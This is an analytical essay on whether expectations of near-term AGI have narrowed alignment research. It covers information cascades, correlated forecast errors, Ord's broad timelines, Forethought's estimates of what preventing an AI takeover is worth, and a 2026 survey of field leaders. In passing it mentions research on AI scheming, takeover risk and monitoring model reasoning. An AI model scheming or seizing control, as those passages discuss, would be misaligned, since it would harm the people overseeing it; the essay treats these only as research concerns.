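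Shrinking timelines seem to discourage safety researchers from writing papers, as the journalist Celia Ford reports in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

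These are two people's impressions, and nobody has counted the papers that researchers decided not to write. Hilton was also describing a hypothetical colleague's reasoning. In the comments on Transformer, one reader replied that most scholars in MATS, a large training programme for new alignment researchers, do publish at a main conference. Another said the criticism was a few years out of date because training organisations now recruit well outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities. BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises on LinkedIn. A third, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with Ford and thought the field overemphasised fast progress within the existing paradigm.

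Researchers also have a better reason than impatience to avoid peer review. Ford reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews. Most machine learning researchers, whatever their timelines, now post papers online before peer review, so fast publication alone doesn't show that a belief in short timelines has lowered the field's standards.

Ahmed's critics could point out that the First Monday study was also reviewed in an unusual way. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers on power in AI that were struggling to get published, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. The editors thought earlier reviewers had objected more to the subject than to the evidence. Alignment researchers who publish on LessWrong have often had similar experiences with academic reviewers, who until recently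 considered alignment very fringe.

Ford's report is more informative about how social ties influence the choice of problem. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, note that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." If they are right, fashion and money matter a lot. But many people in the field consider mechanistic interpretability slow and uncertain, so it is hard to attribute its popularity to everyone expecting AGI in three years.

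Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on scheming with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, when researchers who badly wanted to find language in apes tended to see it. The paper raises the concern that most papers on scheming come from a small, tight-knit group who expect AGI soon and may read too much into odd behaviour by AI models. It argues for making research on scheming more careful rather than doing less of it. If the concern is right, the belief that AGI is near would distort what researchers find, whether or not it also affects which projects they choose.

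In a 2024 interview, Ahmed proposed testing people who expect either disaster or utopia in three to five years by seeing what they say when that time has passed, which will be 2027 at the earliest. The test is less decisive than it sounds, because someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2029 would not be refuted if it hadn't arrived by then, although a whole community of such people would need to explain why it hadn't.

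### Shared words and shared promises

People may seem to agree about AGI partly because they use the same word for different things. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this the "illusion of consensus" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. The shared term makes people seem to share a goal when they disagree about what the goal is. Their paper is about AI research as a whole, but the same thing can happen with forecasts, since people who say "AGI by 2030" often mean different systems.

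Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that some researchers have defined AGI thoughtfully, but they object to it as a goal even when it is well defined. They think a research field should have many specific goals, and that the word "AGI" carries so much cultural baggage that it encourages hype however carefully people define it. Their objection is weaker against forecasts than against goals, because a forecaster who specifies the capability, as Kokotajlo does, hasn't asked anyone else to pursue it.

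They also warn of a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead a field to adopt goals that it can't justify on their merits. Their example is deep learning, which most AI researchers ignored for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. The example shows a consensus going wrong, but it doesn't obviously favour the critics, because a small group with an unpopular view of the future of AI turned out to be right. Many people with short timelines would say that this describes them too.

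The sociology of expectations is a more general theory of how shared beliefs about a technology's future affect research. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises its main idea, which goes back to Harro van Lente in the 1990s and Mads Borup and colleagues in 2006. When people promise a technology, they attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. In van Lente's account, the promise then becomes a requirement. Researchers who accepted money because of it have to deliver, and others who want support have to show how their own work fits in.

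In alignment, the requirement might be a question on a grant application. Suppose a large funder expects AGI by 2030 and asks every applicant how their project would help if that happened. An applicant who expects AGI in 2050 now has a reason to propose something quick. If they do, the funder's forecast has changed their research, but a survey of timelines would miss this because they still expect AGI in 2050.

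Some people shape these expectations more than others. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that people differ in their ability to create hype, and that charismatic leaders often use it to build collective belief. *The Compulsory Imaginary* borrows the term "vanguard vision" for futures described by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to say which futures are possible. The leaders of AI companies fit this description well. Their forecasts deserve attention because they know things about their models that outsiders don't, but also caution because they use those forecasts to raise money.

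Alignment researchers usually warn about AGI rather than promise it, but in the Overthink interview, Ahmed repeats an argument by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that people who say AI is too powerful to keep developing are adding to the hype.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a stronger claim to Hendrix, that DeepMind's founders started the company because they already believed superintelligence would be the most important event in history. If so, the belief came before most of the evidence and then helped to produce it. A forecast that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars to AI may come true partly because of that money. Estimates of when AGI will arrive should take the money into account, whatever the reason it was invested.

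### How a belief can grow without new evidence

A view can become much more common in a field than in the wider population without anyone changing their mind, if people who hold it are more likely to join. Suppose 10,000 computer science students read about AI risk and 10% of them expect AGI soon. If 20% of those students join the alignment field and only 2% of the others do, the field gains 200 people with short timelines and 180 without, so just over half of its new members hold a view that only 10% of the students held.

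Ahmed noticed something similar about the people who joined. Most people the team came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or maths, with some from philosophy and physics. They had often read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. But reading the same books doesn't necessarily lead people to the same timeline, and Ord himself now argues against planning for an early arrival.

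Selection also doesn't show that the belief is wrong. People who think volcanoes are dangerous are more likely to become volcanologists, and they are right about the danger. Selection affects sceptics too, since someone who thought AI would soon transform everything would probably not spend a decade on a technique that is only useful if that doesn't happen.

Once people have joined, they influence one another through deference, which means adopting or shifting a belief because others hold it, without checking their reasons. Suppose a new researcher's own analysis points to 2045, but three respected colleagues say 2030. The researcher moves halfway and tells people "2037". This is sensible if the colleagues know more. But if all three got their date from the same forecaster, the researcher has counted one opinion three times. The next person who hears "2037" will treat it as an independent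 estimate and count the forecaster's opinion again.

A dispute over an 80,000 Hours career guide shows how a belief can spread without its evidence. A draft of the guide told software engineers that "many experts now think" current machine learning methods could plausibly lead to transformative AI. An outside reader objected that "now" implied a growing number of experts, and asked for a source. Someone at Anthropic replied that the number was growing and that the point was too important to lose to "measurability bias", and the guide kept the claim without citing a source.

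The outside reader thought the person at Anthropic was probably right. The guide's author later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the claim was fairly weak and rested on surveys and conversations with several researchers, but an engineer choosing a career would have seen only the conclusion.

Ben Garfinkel, then an AI risk researcher at Oxford, raised the problem of deference from inside the community in 2020. He remembered that a few years earlier, people had felt that short timelines were more likely than not. They had wondered whether to encourage anyone to start a machine learning PhD, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. By 2020 this mood had faded. Garfinkel didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change, because many of the arguments that had calmed people could have been published a decade before, and some were. He suspected there had been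 "too much epistemic deference within the community", though he stressed that he wasn't sure what had happened.

One researcher replied that they had seen no such swing and recalled only a joke about whether there was time to finish a PhD. The researcher did remember people spending a long time interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. For a while there was a rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", but nobody seemed to know which people, or how short. The researcher thought everyone involved would have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

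The same discussion contains a good counterexample to the idea that people simply absorb the views of those around them. In the reply, the suggested reason for the change in opinions was that younger people with a background in machine learning were joining. Rohin Shah, one of the people named, pointed out that he had come from programming languages, Adam Gleave from distributed systems and Paul Christiano from theoretical computer science. Shah suspected they had all turned to machine learning because they disagreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach. Their choice of research seems to have followed from a judgement about what would work, which they did not get from their training.

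Garfinkel added two qualifications that weaken the critics' case. The community might have given AI about the right amount of attention even if its reasons were poor, because so few people were working on the problem in 2017. The calmer views of 2020 might also be the mistaken ones, and AI progress since then makes this second possibility look much more likely now.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people copy one another's conclusions, so agreement grows without new evidence. This can happen even if everyone is rational. In a hypothetical example, researchers announce one at a time whether they expect AGI "soon" or "late", after hearing all earlier announcements. They start with no opinion either way, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three.

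1. The first researcher has nothing else to go on and announces what their evidence suggests.
2. The second combines their evidence with the first announcement. If the two conflict, they cancel out, and we can assume that the second researcher goes with their own evidence.
3. If the first two both said "soon", the third should say "soon" as well, even if their own evidence points to "late", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one.
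4. Everyone after that is in the same position as the third researcher, so they all say "soon".

If the first two disagree, the process starts again with the next pair. Each pair has a one in nine chance of both being wrong and a four in nine chance of both being right, so the group eventually settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If 59 researchers instead each announced what their own evidence suggested and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time, though both groups might look equally convinced to an outsider.

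Many of the people with the shortest timelines have published long explanations of their reasoning, which readers can check instead of copying the forecast date. Information cascades should therefore be weaker among people who read these arguments than among people who only hear a number in conversation.

The standard remedy is for people to say what they believed before hearing other people's opinions, which the community calls an "inside view". An "all-things-considered" view also takes those opinions into account. Some forecasters give both, and McLean asked interviewees to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer. Several interviewees still listed too little independent thought among the movement's mistakes. Asking for inside views helps with copying, but it can't correct for selection, and people who have read the same books may make the same mistake independently.

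*aog's Shortform* argues that groups can also benefit from thinking alike, because a close "intellectual scene" can develop ideas that would seem strange to outsiders, which makes original progress more likely. aog sees at least two influential scenes within AI risk. One includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and much of LessWrong, has a high p(doom) and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Redwood Research and Anthropic and concentrates on practical safety techniques. Researchers who adopt the views of those around them would end up with different views depending on which scene they joined, so deference could reduce the range of views within each scene but not across the whole field.

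### How much a consensus is worth

Statisticians can calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of a consensus. Suppose *n* people each make an estimate, their errors are equally large on average, and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 59 people and no correlation, the answer is 59. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, it is 59 / (1 + 58 × 0.5) = 59 / 30, or about two. The table gives other cases. Its last column shows the typical error of the group's average, assuming that each person's forecast has a typical error of ten years.

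| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions from 59 people | Independent opinions from 590 people | Typical error of the average of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 590 | 1.3 years |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 3.4 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.1 years |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9.5 years |

Even a slight correlation between people's opinions removes most of the value of asking a large group, because the group's answers are never worth more than 1/*r* independent opinions, where *r* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two, so making a large group ten times larger adds almost nothing. A large survey of the alignment community could therefore measure its members' opinions very precisely but provide little more information about AGI than a conversation with two of them.

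In the formula, *r* is the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. If 59 people agree because they have all understood the same good evidence, their opinions are highly correlated but their errors may be small. Nobody knows *r* for AI timelines, and it would be very hard to measure without a record of resolved forecasts. Critics can show that it is probably well above zero, since the forecasters share training, reading and friends, but not that it is 0.5.

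Shared errors also don't make a consensus worse than a single opinion. At a correlation of 0.5, the community's forecast still deserves about as much weight as the forecasts of two independent experts, and two experts who expect AGI by 2030 would be worth listening to. The formula applies to people outside the community too. The computational physicists who laughed at the idea that AI could soon do their jobs were all in the same room, so their opinions may not have been independent either.

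### Cascades can also make timelines too long

Critics usually assume that copying has made the community's timelines too short, but Kokotajlo has argued the opposite. In an old forum exchange, he had described timelines of more than 20 years as "long", and another user objected that the word presented his own view as the consensus. The most comprehensive investigation that user knew of had a median about 35 years away, and surveys of machine learning experts gave even later dates. The user said that talking as though everyone agreed on something shorter was the sort of thing that raised worries about information cascades.

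Kokotajlo answered that there was no consensus in either direction, and that if calling 20 years "long" presupposed one, so did calling 10 years "short". He suggested dropping both words and using numbers instead, and the other user agreed.

But Kokotajlo also said that cascades were a big problem and one of the main reasons people's timelines were as long as they were. When he had polled readers, their inside-view timelines were notably shorter than their all-things-considered ones, so deferring to others had lengthened their estimates. He added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet about it or were evasive about their arguments, and that the public thought short timelines were crazier than long ones.

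Kokotajlo called the poll weak evidence, and its respondents had chosen to read his post. It does show that deference can make people's timelines longer or shorter, depending on whom they defer to. When he wrote, a researcher who deferred to the experts would have moved towards later dates, but a new researcher who defers to colleagues at an AI safety nonprofit in 2026 will probably move towards earlier ones.

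When a belief has spread socially, a researcher should put less weight on the number of people who hold it, but can't conclude from how it spread that it is false, or even which way it is likely to be wrong. Someone who discounts the community's agreement still has to consider the arguments and the evidence from AI progress, and may well end up with a short timeline.

A researcher can also discount a consensus without adopting its critics' view. Suppose the researcher choosing between the monitor and the theory gives equal weight to the community's 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a sceptic's 10%. The combined chance is 30%, so the theory has to be worth about 1.4 times as much as the monitor to justify choosing it.

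## The case that research should not narrow even if time may be short

A researcher can think that AGI may well arrive by 2030, and that early dates deserve extra weight, without concluding that the field should stick to quick work. Some defenders of slower research think there is probably more time than their colleagues assume. Others think slow research is worth starting even if time is short, because AI might finish it or because nobody can predict when a discovery will come.

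### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should have neither a short timeline nor a long one, because too many informed people disagree. A researcher who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2029 has to assume that equally well-informed colleagues who expect it in 2045 are almost certainly wrong, even though the other side in a dispute between equals is right half the time.

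The forecasters also give wide ranges. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and is also wide.

The worry about information cascades does little damage to this argument, because Ord relies on people's disagreement, which copying would tend to hide.

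Ord uses the example of a book to show what a wide distribution means for a slow project. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there wasn't time to write another. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the publishing deal, the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for it to reach people. But Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

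The same calculation gives very different results for people with other timelines. The last two columns of the table show how many times more valuable a five-year project has to be than one that is useful immediately.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Value the five-year project keeps | Equal leverage at all dates | Double leverage if AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.5 |
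| 50% | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 199 |

Under Ord's forecast, a slow project only has to be slightly better than the quick alternative to be worth choosing. If there were a 90% chance that it would pay off too late, only an exceptional project would still be worth it. Ord guesses that, even after allowing for timelines, people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

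Ord thinks some slow projects are exceptional because they compound. He and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord also remembers Allan Dafoe trying to found a field called "AI governance" ten years ago, when Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord happened to see both successes up close, so they are weaker evidence of how often slow projects succeed than of how much they can achieve.

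Ord favours hedging, which means giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and academics do far too little of it. He isn't sure that people who already work on AI risk focus on early dates more than hedging justifies, because nobody knows what the whole field is working on. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he adds that individuals don't need to hedge and can specialise, but the field should make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. He also thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI makes years of work obsolete, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether the project was a good bet.

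Greenblatt accepts Ord's wide distribution but rejects his advice, because he sees more leverage in scenarios where AI arrives early. He also disputes that deferring to other experts makes much difference to his plans, because it makes his median somewhat later but also raises his probability of a very early arrival.

Another reader of *Broad Timelines* thought the community was hedging badly in the opposite direction. This reader argued that too few people work on slowing AI down, and that researchers who study problems other than alignment almost never ask how those problems could be solved on a short timeline. If so, part of the field is planning for early dates while another part tacitly assumes late ones, and the community as a whole may not be betting on any particular timeline.

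### What preventing a takeover is worth

Arguments about leverage usually compare how much a person could lower the risk of catastrophe at different dates. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in their research note for Forethought, also ask how good the future would be if the catastrophe didn't happen. They separate two ways of having an impact:

- Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover
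- Trajectory impact = improvement in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

An alignment researcher mostly has the first kind of impact. Someone who works on preventing an AI-assisted coup mostly has the second.

Taylor and MacAskill then compare scenarios in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a near-best future, and multiply the probabilities of avoiding four things that could prevent it. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps in the list have gone well. These are Taylor's estimates, with MacAskill's result underneath:

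| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| People reflect well and different groups can compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Taylor's product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| MacAskill's product | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

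The note gives Taylor's last product as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to 0.16. The order is the same either way.

The future is worth about 30% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and about 50% more by MacAskill's. If AI research is automated by 2027, progress will probably be sudden, which makes it easier for a small group to seize power. If automation takes until 2045, China is more likely to be in the lead. Taylor and MacAskill both put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China becomes dominant.

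Taylor and MacAskill had expected the long timeline to look best, and they say the short timeline could easily have come first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on a different day. They consider these numbers less important than the conceptual point that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world would then use its future well.

Taylor and MacAskill's advice depends on what a person can contribute. On MacAskill's figures, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if the timeline is 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points on that timeline. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this threshold, because on a short timeline the field would lack talent and have no time to train more people.

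Funders, by contrast, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027. By 2035 there would be more organisations to fund and perhaps AI researchers to hire. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would be between two and six times as large.

The note tentatively recommends that people trying to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover focus on timelines of ten years or more, because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit from their work on those timelines.

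This argument gives only limited support to slow alignment research. A difference of 30% to 50% is small next to the threefold leverage that tlevin assigned to the years before 2029, and Taylor and MacAskill themselves advise experienced alignment researchers to focus on the early dates. Their argument applies mainly to funders of training and new research agendas, and to people working on something other than takeover. Greenblatt said he was more sympathetic to this counterargument than to any other, but he doubted that a large share of the work should go towards improving the future and that such work has more leverage on long timelines.

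### Leaving work for AI to finish

Vladimir Nesov's argument, unlike Ord's, still holds for someone who is confident that AI will arrive soon. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) points out that a research agenda can be useful even if it is unfinished. Once AI can do alignment research, somebody will have to tell it what to work on. If researchers have worked out the main questions and confusions in a difficult area, they can give the AI that work as a starting point. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what matters.

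Nesov has in mind work such as decision theory and agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents), which might otherwise take people decades to make practical. On this view, a researcher with three years left should make as much partial progress as possible.

A user named Charbel-Raphaël replied that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. It takes time away from monitoring existing models and from policy. The theory may also be wrong, and giving it to an AI could then entrench bad ideas. It might be better to give the AI a little high-quality guidance on how to check its results. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who enjoy theory have an obvious reason to want this argument to be true. He may be right, but people who enjoy building monitors have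 a similar motive to reject the argument.

The factor of ten is a guess, but it isn't hard to reach a similar figure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers have an AI they can trust with alignment research, a 40% chance that they give it this agenda, and that the human head start is worth half as much as the finished theory. Multiplying these gives a tenth of the original value.

In the example of the monitor and the theory, the theory was worthless in the half of cases where AGI arrived before 2033. If it keeps a tenth of its value in those cases, the value it needs to be the better choice falls only slightly, from twice the monitor's to 1.8 times. But if AGI is certain to arrive before 2033, the theory goes from worthless to the better choice, provided its full value is more than ten times the monitor's. So Nesov's argument matters most to people with the shortest timelines.

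Other readers asked who would run the handed-over agendas. One thought the leaders of AI companies would decide, so theorists should spend their time building credibility with them. Another replied that outsiders can already use nearly the best models for their own research, and that this will continue as long as one leading company keeps selling access. Sceptics answered that companies could keep most of their computing power for themselves and might restrict their strongest models because of the danger of misuse. If progress also accelerates, a model 90 days behind the best could be far weaker.

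Introducing an interview with Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin notes that AI companies plan to redirect AI labour to alignment and security at the critical time, but that none has committed to a specific fraction. A theorist who hopes to hand over an agenda to AI is therefore relying on a decision that the companies will make under heavy competitive pressure.

The value of a head start also depends on what AI still can't do well when it takes over the research. In the interview about timelines, Ord distinguishes between proving a theorem and inventing a theory, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, that lets people ask new questions. In July 2026, he called AI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős impressive, but said AI had shown no sign of inventing theories. *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar point the following month, saying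 the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

If AI can settle precisely stated questions but is worse at choosing them, then a theorist who turns a vague worry about AI into a precise question is doing the work Nesov recommends. The theorist's advantage might not last. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

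### Waiting for cheaper engineering

If AI will soon write research code cheaply, a researcher can save a lot of time by putting off code-heavy projects. One AI safety researcher made this case in early 2025 with an analogy from space travel. A probe sent to Alpha Centauri in 2040 would probably overtake one sent in 2025 because it would have better engines.

The researcher suggested assuming that the coding time for a project halves every year. Suppose a project needs two months of thought and twelve months of coding. Someone who starts now finishes in month 14. Someone who waits two years needs three months for the coding and finishes in month 29. Waiting frees nine months for other things but delays the result by fifteen months.

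The researcher then reviewed five of their own papers from 2024 and judged about half of them mistimed. One described a contest in which teams tried to extract secrets from language models, but the project had taken a lot of engineering and the models were already out of date. The researcher judged another paper well timed because others soon built on its finding that a single direction inside a network controls whether a model refuses requests. The researcher also made exceptions for security flaws, for results that could inform a current policy debate and for projects that teach lasting skills.

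This reverses part of the usual inference from short timelines. Someone who expects rapid AI progress might spend this year on ideas and detailed plans, which make up most foundational research, and leave the building until later. The premise about coding has held up well. When the researcher was writing, OpenAI's o3 model solved about 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. By 2026, Africa described the main version of the test as saturated.

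The same logic could apply to theory. Africa tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-defined mathematical work only 6 to 12 months after it automates experimental machine learning. A theorist who wants to benefit from waiting should therefore put off long proofs as well as code, and focus on deciding what to prove.

Waiting for better AI has its own risks. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* recommends scheduling projects by when AI will be able to automate them, but also building the systems for automated safety research early. It quotes Greenblatt, who expects delays in putting AI to work on safety and thinks they could waste half the benefit of faster research. Ord worries that AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, so that safety falls further behind while people wait. Leaving everything to a final sprint also requires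 knowing when the end is coming, which a researcher with a wide timeline doesn't know.

### Discovery on a deadline

Richard Ngo objects to even asking when research will prove useful. He was replying to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which a team explained its change of direction and said it wanted its work to prove useful within about ten years. Ngo thinks this reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from "open-ended curiosity and a drive to uncover deep truths". Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo thinks a sense of scarcity would have hindered them if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years.

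Ngo distinguishes three kinds of work. Some researchers mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and others use engineering methods to make models somewhat safer. He wants more people to do the third kind, which he calls science. It could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let researchers know in advance that a method works. He considers agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability almost the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good, and is unsure whether much of the rest helps or does harm.

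Ngo prefers science because he thinks engineering-type work can easily backfire, and that relying on it means relying on luck. His argument differs from the pessimist's case for long shots, since he puts p(doom) below 50% and doesn't claim that everyone will die unless somebody figures out how intelligence works.

Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should lean towards it. Monitoring a model's reasoning, for example, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would. Shah agreed that such work might turn out to be harmful but thought it reduced risk substantially on average. He added that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science.

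Ngo and Shah ended up closer to agreement than they began. Ngo had written that everyone seemed to have given up. He later said that he had oversimplified the views of people like Shah into that position, while Shah had oversimplified his into "doomerism". They still disagreed about whether incremental work reliably makes things better, and neither had data on it.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence that following curiosity leads to discoveries, because they are famous for having succeeded, and most people who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing are forgotten. Darwin also took about two decades to publish his theory of natural selection after working it out, which makes him a poor model for someone who expects AGI in 2030.

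Even if most progress is incremental, as Shah argued, the incremental work may depend on a few discoveries that nobody planned. Another participant supported Ngo by citing Patrick Collison, who compared effective altruism to a new metal detector that is very good at finding some metals. Collison thought the world needed other detectors too, and doubted that an effective altruist in the eighteenth century would have advised David Hume to write *A Treatise of Human Nature*.

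It is also unclear how much of this dispute is about timelines, since two researchers who both expect AGI in 2045 could still disagree. The DeepMind team says quick feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, because researchers without it can easily fool themselves. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that requiring interpretability to beat simpler methods on practical tests favors work that does well on the tests, whether or not it produces any understanding.

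### When a timeline changes the plan

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that timelines hardly matter to the choice of research. He thought that at any given time, a competent team could implement, test and deploy the best existing alignment idea within about 18 months, and probably in under six. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have 10 years or 100. He put the cutoff for recruiting and training people at about five years.

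His readers found several ways in which timelines could matter beyond the cutoff:

- Daniel Paleka noted that a short timeline makes it more likely that dangerous AI will resemble current models. Interpretability tools built for one kind of network might fail on another. Wentworth agreed that this was highly relevant, but said researchers should then forecast the kind of network directly.
- jacob_cannell argued that the most abstract contributions to an invention come first. The basic principles of aerodynamics were decades old by the time the Wright brothers were building aircraft. If AGI is less than ten years away, most of the useful theory may already exist, and with less than five years left it may be best to become an engineer.
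- sudo thought some alignment ideas are worth developing only on a long timeline, such as work on defining what an agent is. Containing an AI more securely might buy only a few weeks, but researchers could do it quickly.

Wentworth considered the last of these a crux. He expects good foundational research to tackle bottlenecks that many approaches share, so that each advance brings some immediate benefit. His work on abstraction, for example, began with agent foundations and later proved potentially relevant to interpretability tools. If he is right, a theorist doesn't face an all-or-nothing deadline, and the earlier example was too pessimistic about how theory becomes useful. His view would be easier to believe with more examples, particularly of theory that changed what a developer did.

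The 18-month figure is Wentworth's estimate of how long a complicated software project takes when the engineers have no unsolved research problems. He didn't test it against any alignment method. When sudo asked what would follow if deployment took five years, Wentworth agreed that he would then care a little about the difference between 10 years and 100.

Wentworth could mostly ignore timelines in 2022 because few people gave AGI a serious chance of arriving within 18 months. But Ord reports that Kokotajlo now gives a 10% chance that AI will match top human experts within about a year. Anyone who accepts such numbers should conclude, by Wentworth's own rule, that timelines now matter and that some people should be putting the best current ideas into practice.

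### If AGI will arrive within three years

Suppose a researcher is still 90% sure, after considering all the disagreement, that AGI will arrive within three years. Most of Ord's case no longer applies to that person. It is still a reason to doubt the 90%, and a reason for the field to keep some people planning for later dates, but for this researcher to choose a five-year project, it would have to be at least ten times as valuable as a quick one. Forethought's comparison between dates is also much weaker. Its distinction between two kinds of impact still applies, because Taylor and MacAskill put the chance of extreme concentration of power on the shortest timeline at 20% to 24% even without an AI takeover. A researcher with very short timelines might do more good by helping to prevent a coup than by slightly reducing the risk of an AI takeover.

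Ngo's doubts about harmful engineering work apply whether timelines are short or long, but the great discovery he hopes for has to come soon enough for somebody to use it. That is more plausible if AI can take over the research, as Nesov proposes.

Nesov's argument holds up best, since he wrote it for this situation. It still depends on an AI that people can trust and a company willing to run the agenda. The case for delaying engineering also holds up, but in a weaker form, because a researcher who puts off coding until AI makes it easier still has to leave enough time for a developer to adopt the result.

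If AGI is three years away, Wentworth's rule would allow about 18 months of research on better ideas before the 18 months needed to deploy the best one. It would already be too late to start training a new researcher who needs five years. But this schedule works only if AGI does not arrive early, and someone who expects AGI "within three years" usually thinks it might come in one. A field full of such people would therefore still want some of them to start deploying what they have now.

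## Whether alignment researchers share a timeline, and whether it goes with their priorities

If timelines determine what alignment researchers work on, those who expect AGI soon should have different priorities from those who expect it later. Surveys can show whether they do, and whether the field shares a timeline, although most surveys cover small groups of people who chose to take part.

### What leaders in the field expected in early 2026

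The most recent evidence comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers asked attendees when they expected AGI, how likely a catastrophe was and where resources should go. They published the answers of the 59 people who consented to publication.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had put it to use. For p(doom), they asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100".

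| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |
| p(doom) | 25% | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |

The attendees had fairly similar timelines. Almost three quarters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and nobody put their 50% date later than 2045. They disagreed much more about p(doom), which nine of them put at 70% or more.

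The two median dates happen to match those in the monitor and theory example, so a typical attendee should think a theory ready in 2033 has an even chance of being too late.

At the time, 2033 was seven years away, which is longer than most people now mean by a short timeline. But the definition includes physical work, and one attendee said their dates would be one to three years earlier if it covered only computer jobs.

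People who name the same median can also have very different timelines. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Someone with a tail that long has more reason to start a 20-year project than someone who gives the same median but almost rules out a date after 2045. The survey recorded at most two points on each person's distribution, so it can't show how many attendees had long tails.

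Some of the disagreement about p(doom) was over what counts as doom. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

### Whether shorter timelines went with different priorities

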